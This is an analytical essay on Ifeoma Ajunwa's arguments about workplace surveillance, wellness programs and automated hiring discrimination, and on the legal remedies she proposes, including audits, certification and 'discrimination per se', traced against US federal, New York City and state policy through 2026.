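Defenders can answer that a program's design matters. Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues (2024), in *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program*, point out that many programs don't meet the federal criteria for a comprehensive one. They cite an earlier study of a program that did, in which nearly half of the enrolled employees at moderate or high risk of heart disease did better than predicted. That study followed people who had enrolled, so it can't rule out that they were already trying to get healthier. Reif and colleagues also describe the Illinois program as comprehensive.

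Based on who joined the program in the Illinois trial, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) suggest in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* that a program may save an employer money without improving anyone's health, if it helps to attract or keep workers whose medical care costs less. This supports Ajunwa's fear of discrimination, but her proposed privacy laws would not prevent this form of it. An employer could attract healthier workers without looking at anyone's file, by offering a perk that healthy people like and sick people find tiresome.

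### Monitoring and the "fungible cogs"

*Limitless Worker Surveillance* is half about wellness programs and half about productivity apps. The authors argue that surveillance used to have a practical limit. Henry Ford sent investigators into his workers' homes, but they could not follow workers everywhere, as a phone app can. The authors accept that employers have a clear interest in whether work is on time and good enough, but they object to monitoring that continues after work.

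Their main example is a California executive who sued her employer. She alleged that it fired her for deleting Xora, an app that tracked her outside working hours, and that her boss had admitted checking how fast she drove. In the Connecticut Public interview, Ajunwa told what appears to be the same story, but as established fact, and added that the manager had harassed the woman with details of her personal life.

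Ajunwa (2017) makes a much larger claim in her Atlantic essay, *Surveillance is Turning Workers Into Fungible Cogs*. She asks what use a democracy is if employers reduce workers to "quantifiable and fungible cogs" (fungible means interchangeable) and discard them at the first sign of human frailty. She counts the freedom to direct one's everyday working life as part of democracy, so by her definition close surveillance harms democracy directly. She doesn't argue that it also harms democracy in the narrower sense of voting and free speech, though she could have used a press report, cited in *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, that wellness firms mine data on whether employees vote.

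The word "fungible" also fits poorly with the research. In the law review article, Ajunwa and her coauthors contrast older scientific management, which studied the task, with newer methods that study the individual worker. An employer that knows each person's sleep, typing speed and mood can tell its workers apart more easily. Ajunwa could answer that scoring everyone on one scale makes it easier to replace a low-scoring worker with a higher-scoring one. She probably means this, but the essay is too short to spell it out.

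Ajunwa's immediate worry was the Preserving Employee Wellness Programs Act, which she said would let employers collect genetic information through wellness programs. GINA already allowed that, as long as the employer didn't pay for the information. The bill would have removed GINA's limits for programs that stayed within the caps on rewards, so the real change was that employers could offer financial incentives for the information. Democrats on the House Education and the Workforce Committee objected in *Preserving Employee Wellness Programs Act* that the bill would shift costs onto workers who preferred not to disclose health information. The committee's majority replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that employers would still be barred from hiring or firing on genetic grounds. On hiring and firing, the essay's comparison with *Gattaca*, a film in which genes decide who gets which job,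 overstates what the bill would have done.

The bill never became law. ProPublica's *H.R.1313* (2017) records that the committee approved it by 22 votes to 17 in March 2017 and that it reached the House calendar in December, with no later action. It expired when that Congress ended, as an earlier bill of the same name, listed in LegiScan's *US HB1189* (2015), had done in the previous Congress.

### One imagined working day

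In her 2023 book *The Quantified Worker*, Ajunwa describes an invented employee who is subject to all of this. A wristband wakes her and reports her sleep and steps to a wellness program, and in return her employer pays her insurance premium. She has taken a genetic test and tracks her prescriptions and menstrual cycle in an app. To get the job, she answered questions such as how often she smiles, then gripped a pencil during a video interview so that she wouldn't gesture. At work, software logs her keystrokes, takes screenshots and monitors her LinkedIn activity for signs that she might leave, and a door code records how long she spends in the bathroom.

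The passage shows well how much one person might disclose, but it describes no data passing from one system to another. The manager receives no information from the wellness program, and the hiring test doesn't affect the insurance premium. If her premium depended on the genetic test, the employer would be breaking GINA.

Ajunwa then writes that this is "not the future" but "the current plight of workers". Later she describes a coming age of "digital serfs", whose employers monitor them with screenshots, keystroke logs and wristbands. The invented worker is already subject to most of these.

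How closely real workplaces resemble Ajunwa's invented day depends on the tool. In an OECD survey published in 2025, managers at 90% of American firms reported using at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. This strongly supports Ajunwa's view that the practice is ordinary, but it doesn't show that the invented day is, because a firm using just one tool counts toward the 90%, and her worker faces about a dozen. The wristband was still unusual a few years before the book. *Augment Wellness Program with Biometric Monitoring* cites a survey in which 21% of large employers collected biometric data in 2018, up from 14% the year before.

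Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers in a 2022 meta-analysis and found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance and slightly increased stress. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) offer suggestive evidence in *As AI's Power Grows, So Does Our Workday*, which links exposure to AI with longer working days and names closer surveillance as one of the drawbacks, though a job can be exposed to AI without much monitoring. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) uses interviews and content analysis to document how workers experience surveillance and try to resist it, but these methods can't establish how many do.

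### Clinicians

Most of Ajunwa's earlier examples are people with little bargaining power. In 2025 she extended the argument to doctors, in a New England Journal of Medicine article with the law professor Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh. The three discuss the software that reads clinicians' messages and AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write up the notes. Hospitals have adopted scribes quickly because they are expected to reduce paperwork, which clinicians also want. One nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* hoped that AI would finally leave more time for patients.

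The same recording could show an employer how often a doctor departs from the hospital's guidelines. It could also identify what Cohen, Ajunwa and Parikh call "efficiency outliers", clinicians who talk to patients longer than management would like. As with a wellness program, the employer offers something useful and collects data that it can later use for another purpose.

Most of this is a warning about what hospitals could do. But the paper does mention employers that ended the contracts of physicians who missed targets for visit length, so the motive exists even where employers don't yet use the scribe for this. There can also be good reasons to monitor clinicians. A patient who doesn't want the doctor hurried might still reasonably want hospital staff's hand-washing checked. Researchers have tested AI systems that do this, and *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance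 in healthcare settings*, a review of that work, notes that the systems may collect data on identifiable staff.

The laws that Ajunwa favored in 2017 would not separate the two. Her Employee Privacy Protection Act would not have restricted monitoring of workers doing their jobs in the workplace, which includes a scribe's recording of clinicians at work. Her health information act would have protected data about the worker's health, but the health data in these recordings belong to the patient.

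## The remedies Ajunwa proposes and how they have fared

Ajunwa's op-eds grew more specific about what the government should do. In 2018 she asked regulators to pay attention to hiring platforms, and in 2019 she used a New York Times op-ed to call for "new laws and mandates." By May 2023 she had written in WIRED, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "should regulate marketing claims" about AI hiring systems, to discourage deception and let applicants compete fairly.

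Most of Ajunwa's proposals are in her testimony and law review articles. In February 2020, four months after the New York Times op-ed, she testified to a House subcommittee and proposed a new legal claim called discrimination per se, audits and certification of automated hiring systems, and a duty to keep records (transcript in House Committee on Education and Labor, *The Future of Work*, 2021).

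Another witness, the former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, proposed a workers' bill of rights that would let people find out how an algorithm reached a decision about them and challenge it. Yang said that Kyle Behm, the student whom a personality test kept out of supermarket jobs, learned why only because a friend worked at the company.

### Audits and the records they need

In the 2021 article on auditing, Ajunwa argues that employers already have a legal duty to avoid discriminating, and that an employer who hires by software can fulfill it only by checking the software regularly. Her audit would start with the application form. Paper applications used to have a tear-off sheet for race, sex and age, which somebody removed before the hiring manager saw the rest. The software would collect the same facts from every applicant and hide them from the employer until it had made its decision. It would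 also record unsuccessful applications, including those people could not finish. The employer would then compare groups' selection rates using the four-fifths rule, and check whether the applicants the software favored did the job better. An outside auditor would repeat these checks periodically.

The 2018 essay warned that there may be "no sure way to audit hiring decisions", and the 2021 article similarly warns that plaintiffs have "no sure way" to compare the people hired with the people who applied. But the article treats the missing records as a flaw in the software's design, which the law can forbid. This explains why Ajunwa criticized the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a Senate bill that would have required audits but not record-keeping. Federal rules already require employers to keep the applications they receive for a year, but they don't require anyone to create a record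 of an application that the form did not accept.

If an application form asks about race and sex on its last page, the employer won't get answers from people who quit on the second page, so the tear-off sheet would have to come first. The employer's records also can't count people who never saw the ad. Ajunwa told the House subcommittee that "you can't compel applicants" to reveal protected information, but in the article a year later she proposed making the demographic questions mandatory. If the questions stay voluntary and the people who skip them differ from those who answer, the selection rates will be wrong.

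Ajunwa also wants applicants to control their data, which is hard to do while employers are storing more of it. She writes that anonymizing and aggregating the data "easily" resolves this, though her 2015 op-ed on genetic databases was titled "There's No Guarantee of Anonymity". Totals by race and sex are enough for the four-fifths rule. But she also claims that audits could help an employer discover rejected applicants who went on to do very well elsewhere, and for that the employer would have to know who they were.

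### Certification and weak audits

An employer that passed the outside audits could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark in its job ads. Ajunwa's model is LEED, the private scheme that certifies environmentally friendly buildings. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would conduct the audits and promise to keep vendors' trade secrets.

In 2021 she thought either the EEOC or a private body could run the scheme, but she worried that companies could capture the EEOC or that a new president could reverse its policy. Her example was an Obama-era rule requiring employers to report pay by race and sex, which the EEOC's acting chair suspended in 2017. A private certifier's weakness is that its income comes from the companies it certifies. Ajunwa replies that applicants would expose a dishonest mark, but this is hard to reconcile with her broader argument that applicants can't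 tell what the software did to them.

She had a recent example of a weak audit. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and announced the results in January 2021. ORCAA had examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as college recruits, and not the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict who will do well at a particular client. The custom assessments are the ones most likely to copy the client's past hiring. ORCAA acknowledged in its report that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. A customer who heard only that HireVue had passed an independent audit would not know about these limits.

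Ajunwa concedes that this audit "may yet provide the best argument against third party auditing". She still welcomed it as a first step, and she proposes standards that would require an audit to cover a product's most common uses and report how many people from each group the product screened. These standards are a good answer to the problem of scope, but somebody has to write and enforce them. In her 2023 testimony, Ajunwa proposed that the EEOC do so. The agency would require outside audits, either conduct them itself or license private auditors, and develop its own auditing software. Yang had told the House three years earlier that the agency didn't have the staff to evaluate these systems.

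Employers also object to the cost. Ajunwa replies that a system designed to keep the right records could produce a self-audit at no added expense. The calculations themselves may add almost no expense, but outside auditors charge fees, and someone has to investigate any disparity they find.

### Bargaining over data, and paying for it

Ajunwa also proposes that unions bargain over which facts hiring software may consider, what the employer may do with the results, and whether an applicant's profile can move to another employer. Bargaining over the last of these is meant to prevent what she calls algorithmic blackballing. A platform rejects a candidate and keeps their profile. When they apply again years later, perhaps with a new qualification, the platform uses the old profile to reject them again. If the platform sells the profile, other employers may reject them too.

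Unions know what a job involves, so they could usefully challenge requirements unrelated to it. But they represent employees, and the people who need protection here are applicants. Ajunwa accepts that unions don't usually bargain over hiring criteria, but argues that bargaining would cost employers nothing extra because the law already obliges them to bargain. That obligation mostly concerns current employees, however. In *Star Tribune* (1989), the National Labor Relations Board held that a newspaper did not have to bargain over drug tests for job applicants. Ajunwa criticizes big retailers' application forms, but most of these companies have no union in most of their stores.

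Her 2025 essay "AI and Captured Capital" moves from discrimination to the money that companies make from workers' data. It proposes data licensing and a guaranteed income fund. Licensing runs into the problem with consent that Ajunwa and her coauthors identified in 2017. A worker who can't refuse to be monitored can't hold out for a good price either. An income fund avoids this because workers wouldn't have to negotiate individually. Neither proposal would help an applicant find out why hiring software rejected her application.

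### Discrimination per se

Ajunwa's most original legal proposal, discrimination per se, changes who has to prove what. In one of her examples, a 53-year-old applicant faces a form that offers no graduation year before 2000. Someone who graduated in 2000 at 22 was about 43 when Ajunwa published the example, so the menu blocks most graduates older than that.

| Claim | What the applicant must prove | What the employer must prove |
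|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The employer meant to keep older people out | Nothing, though it must offer a lawful reason |
| Disparate impact | The menu shuts out older applicants at a higher rate | It relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Discrimination per se | The menu is plainly suspect | The menu does not shut out older applicants at a higher rate |

Under the first claim, the employer can say that a programmer chose the year 2000 without thinking about it, and the applicant will struggle to show otherwise. Under the second, he needs figures that only the employer could have and that may not exist. Ajunwa's claim would let him start with a screenshot, and the employer would then have to produce audit statistics or lose. This would give employers a strong reason to keep records even if no law required them. The records would have to include unfinished applications,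 though, or the employer could win by showing that it treats everyone who gets past the menu equally.

Ajunwa wants to add the claim to Title VII, which doesn't cover age, so her best-known example would fall outside her remedy unless Congress also changed the age discrimination law. The form that required unlimited availability for a part-time job fits better, because it puts off more women than men and Title VII covers sex.

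The threshold is also vague. In the 2021 version the practice must be "so egregious" that it amounts to discrimination, and in the testimony it must seem "egregiously discriminatory", but neither gives a judge a test to apply. It is also unclear whether an employer with a good reason for a practice could defend it. A warehouse hiring for the night shift has to ask whether applicants can work nights, even if more women than men say no. In an ordinary disparate impact case, it could defend the question as necessary for the job. When Ajunwa described discrimination per se to the EEOC, she said the employer must show that there is no disparate impact and didn't mention a necessity defense. The proposal would be easier to support if she added one.

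The EEOC could not have created the claim by itself. Yang told the House that under Title VII the agency has "sub-regulatory authority" and can issue guidance. Congress has not added the claim.

### Whether existing law is enough

Esther Lander, a lawyer who advises employers and had earlier enforced Title VII at the Justice Department, argued against new laws. In her written testimony, *The Future of Work*, Lander (2020) argued that disparate impact law already covers software. Courts judge an employer's evidence that a tool is job-related using the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. For most AI tools, that evidence would be a study showing that people who score well later do the job well.

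Lander thinks the guidelines also deal with proxy variables and secrecy. She told the subcommittee that an employer could not defend software that learned to prefer one zip code, even if people from there were better workers, because a competent test starts from an analysis of the job. A proper study also has to explain what the tool measures, so a vendor could not excuse itself by calling its software a black box. She added that no published study showed AI tools to be more discriminatory than older employment tests. The later study by Bommasani and colleagues doesn't contradict her, because it didn't compare the vendor's tool with older tests.

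Ajunwa doesn't dispute the standard. One of her four proposals to the EEOC was to announce that the Uniform Guidelines govern hiring algorithms. She disagrees with Lander about an earlier step, because Lander's analysis begins once somebody has shown a disparity, and she argues that applicants can't show one. The guidelines tell employers to keep records of how a test affects each race and sex, but the guidelines don't have the force of law.

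Ajunwa supports her argument with two cases that applicants lost. Warren Gladden, a Black applicant, sued NASA over software called Resumix that had not advanced his résumé. NASA testified that Resumix didn't consider race, sex or age, and the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. That testimony would not rule out the use of proxy variables. Alireza Vazirabadi sued a Denver hospital after stating on its online form that he was over 40 and spoke Farsi. The hospital hired people aged 34 and 28, and the court found that his claim rested "solely on conjecture". Discrimination per se might have helped Vazirabadi, who could point to the questions on the form, but probably not Gladden, who had no suspicious feature to point to.

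A more recent case, *Mobley v. Workday*, gives Lander's view some support. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. At the House hearing, Ajunwa had called it a "gray area" whether an employer could escape liability for intentional discrimination by buying biased software from a vendor. Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The judge let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, and in May 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

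Mobley's case has advanced on an ordinary disparate impact claim, without the employers' selection figures. Suing the vendor also makes sense if the same software rejects people at many companies. But neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. To prove that it does, Mobley needs the data that Ajunwa wants companies to keep, and few rejected applicants can pay for years of litigation to get it.

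### Tools that don't work

A bias audit can't catch every bad hiring tool. Software that picked applicants by coin toss would satisfy the four-fifths rule, because it would pass men and women at about the same rate, but it wouldn't help the employer identify good applicants. An audit could likewise miss the problem with software meant to read emotions from faces, which Ajunwa wanted banned. If such software is as baseless as phrenology, adjusting it until every group gets the same scores won't make it useful.

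Her formal proposals to the EEOC would require employers to show that each variable predicts performance, represents the work or measures a trait that matters for it. She says this would "dissuade" the use of facial analysis, though it would not ban it. One advantage over a ban is that regulators would not have to list the forbidden technologies, and vendors could present any evidence they had. But the requirement works only if somebody asks for the evidence before the tool has rejected thousands of people. Under Title VII as it stands, an employer whose tool affects every group equally doesn't have to show that it works.

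The proposal in WIRED would help here. The FTC can act against deceptive claims without proof of discrimination, so it could pursue a vendor that promised to find the best workers and had no evidence that it did. The advocacy group that complained to the FTC about HireVue in 2019 used this approach, accusing the company of unfair and deceptive practices. The approach would not work against an employer that builds its own software, however, because that employer makes no marketing claims.

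### Federal policy since 2025

Ajunwa's worry about relying on the EEOC proved justified. President Trump issued an order against disparate impact enforcement in April 2025. The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the EEOC, later cited September 2025 reports that the agency would end investigations based only on disparate impact.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race to even out their results. The law firm Felhaber explains in *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* that the opinion targets the Uniform Guidelines themselves. Both Lander and Ajunwa relied on these guidelines.

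The opinion moves the burden of proof in the opposite direction from discrimination per se. Applicants would have to prove that a specific practice directly caused the disparity, and name an alternative that causes less disparity and works equally well for the employer. The employer would need to show only that its practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A store could probably defend a demand for unlimited availability just by saying that it makes scheduling easier.

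Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when Ajunwa testified there, replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so it doesn't force employers to favor anyone. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women who applied to be drivers because of a test it could not show was related to the job, though many of them had already done the work successfully.

The opinion does not change Title VII or end private lawsuits and claims under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But the EEOC has also proposed withdrawing the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Ogletree, an employment law firm, reported that the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take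 effect in January 2027. No final rule had appeared at the time of that report. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, Lander's argument that existing law is enough will lose much of its basis, since she relied on them to answer nearly every concern about AI.

The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to advance a proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce, according to Seyfarth, another employment law firm. The dissenting commissioner argued that employers and investigators need such data to analyze disparate impact. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not replace the records Ajunwa wants, but ending them would reduce the data available to federal investigators, which she had asked to increase.

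### New York City and the states

New York City has tried the remedy closest to Ajunwa's. In her 2021 article, Ajunwa described a city council bill from February 2020 as "similar" to her own proposal, but did not claim to have influenced it. Her influence on the EEOC is better documented. Yang told the House that Ajunwa's testimony to the agency several years earlier had helped it "learn about these issues".

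The bill would have banned the sale of hiring software that was not audited every year against all of the city's employment discrimination law, which covers age, disability and caregiving as well as race and sex. The council passed a narrower version in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must notify applicants and publish a summary of an independent bias audit done within the year before they use a tool. But the audit only has to compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the law sets no score that a tool must reach. The law also applies only where the software largely determines the decision, so an employer that says its recruiters make the final decision may conclude that it is exempt.

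Neither of the application forms in Ajunwa's article would fail this audit. The graduation-year menu discriminates by age, which the audit doesn't measure. The availability question affects women more, but it stops them before the tool scores them, so the audit doesn't count them.

Enforcement has been weak too. The city agency in charge reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

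States have since adopted other parts of the approach. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They don't require audits, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. Applicants in these two states can therefore rely on state law even if the federal guidelines disappear, but those in states without such rules have to depend on Title VII and a private lawyer.
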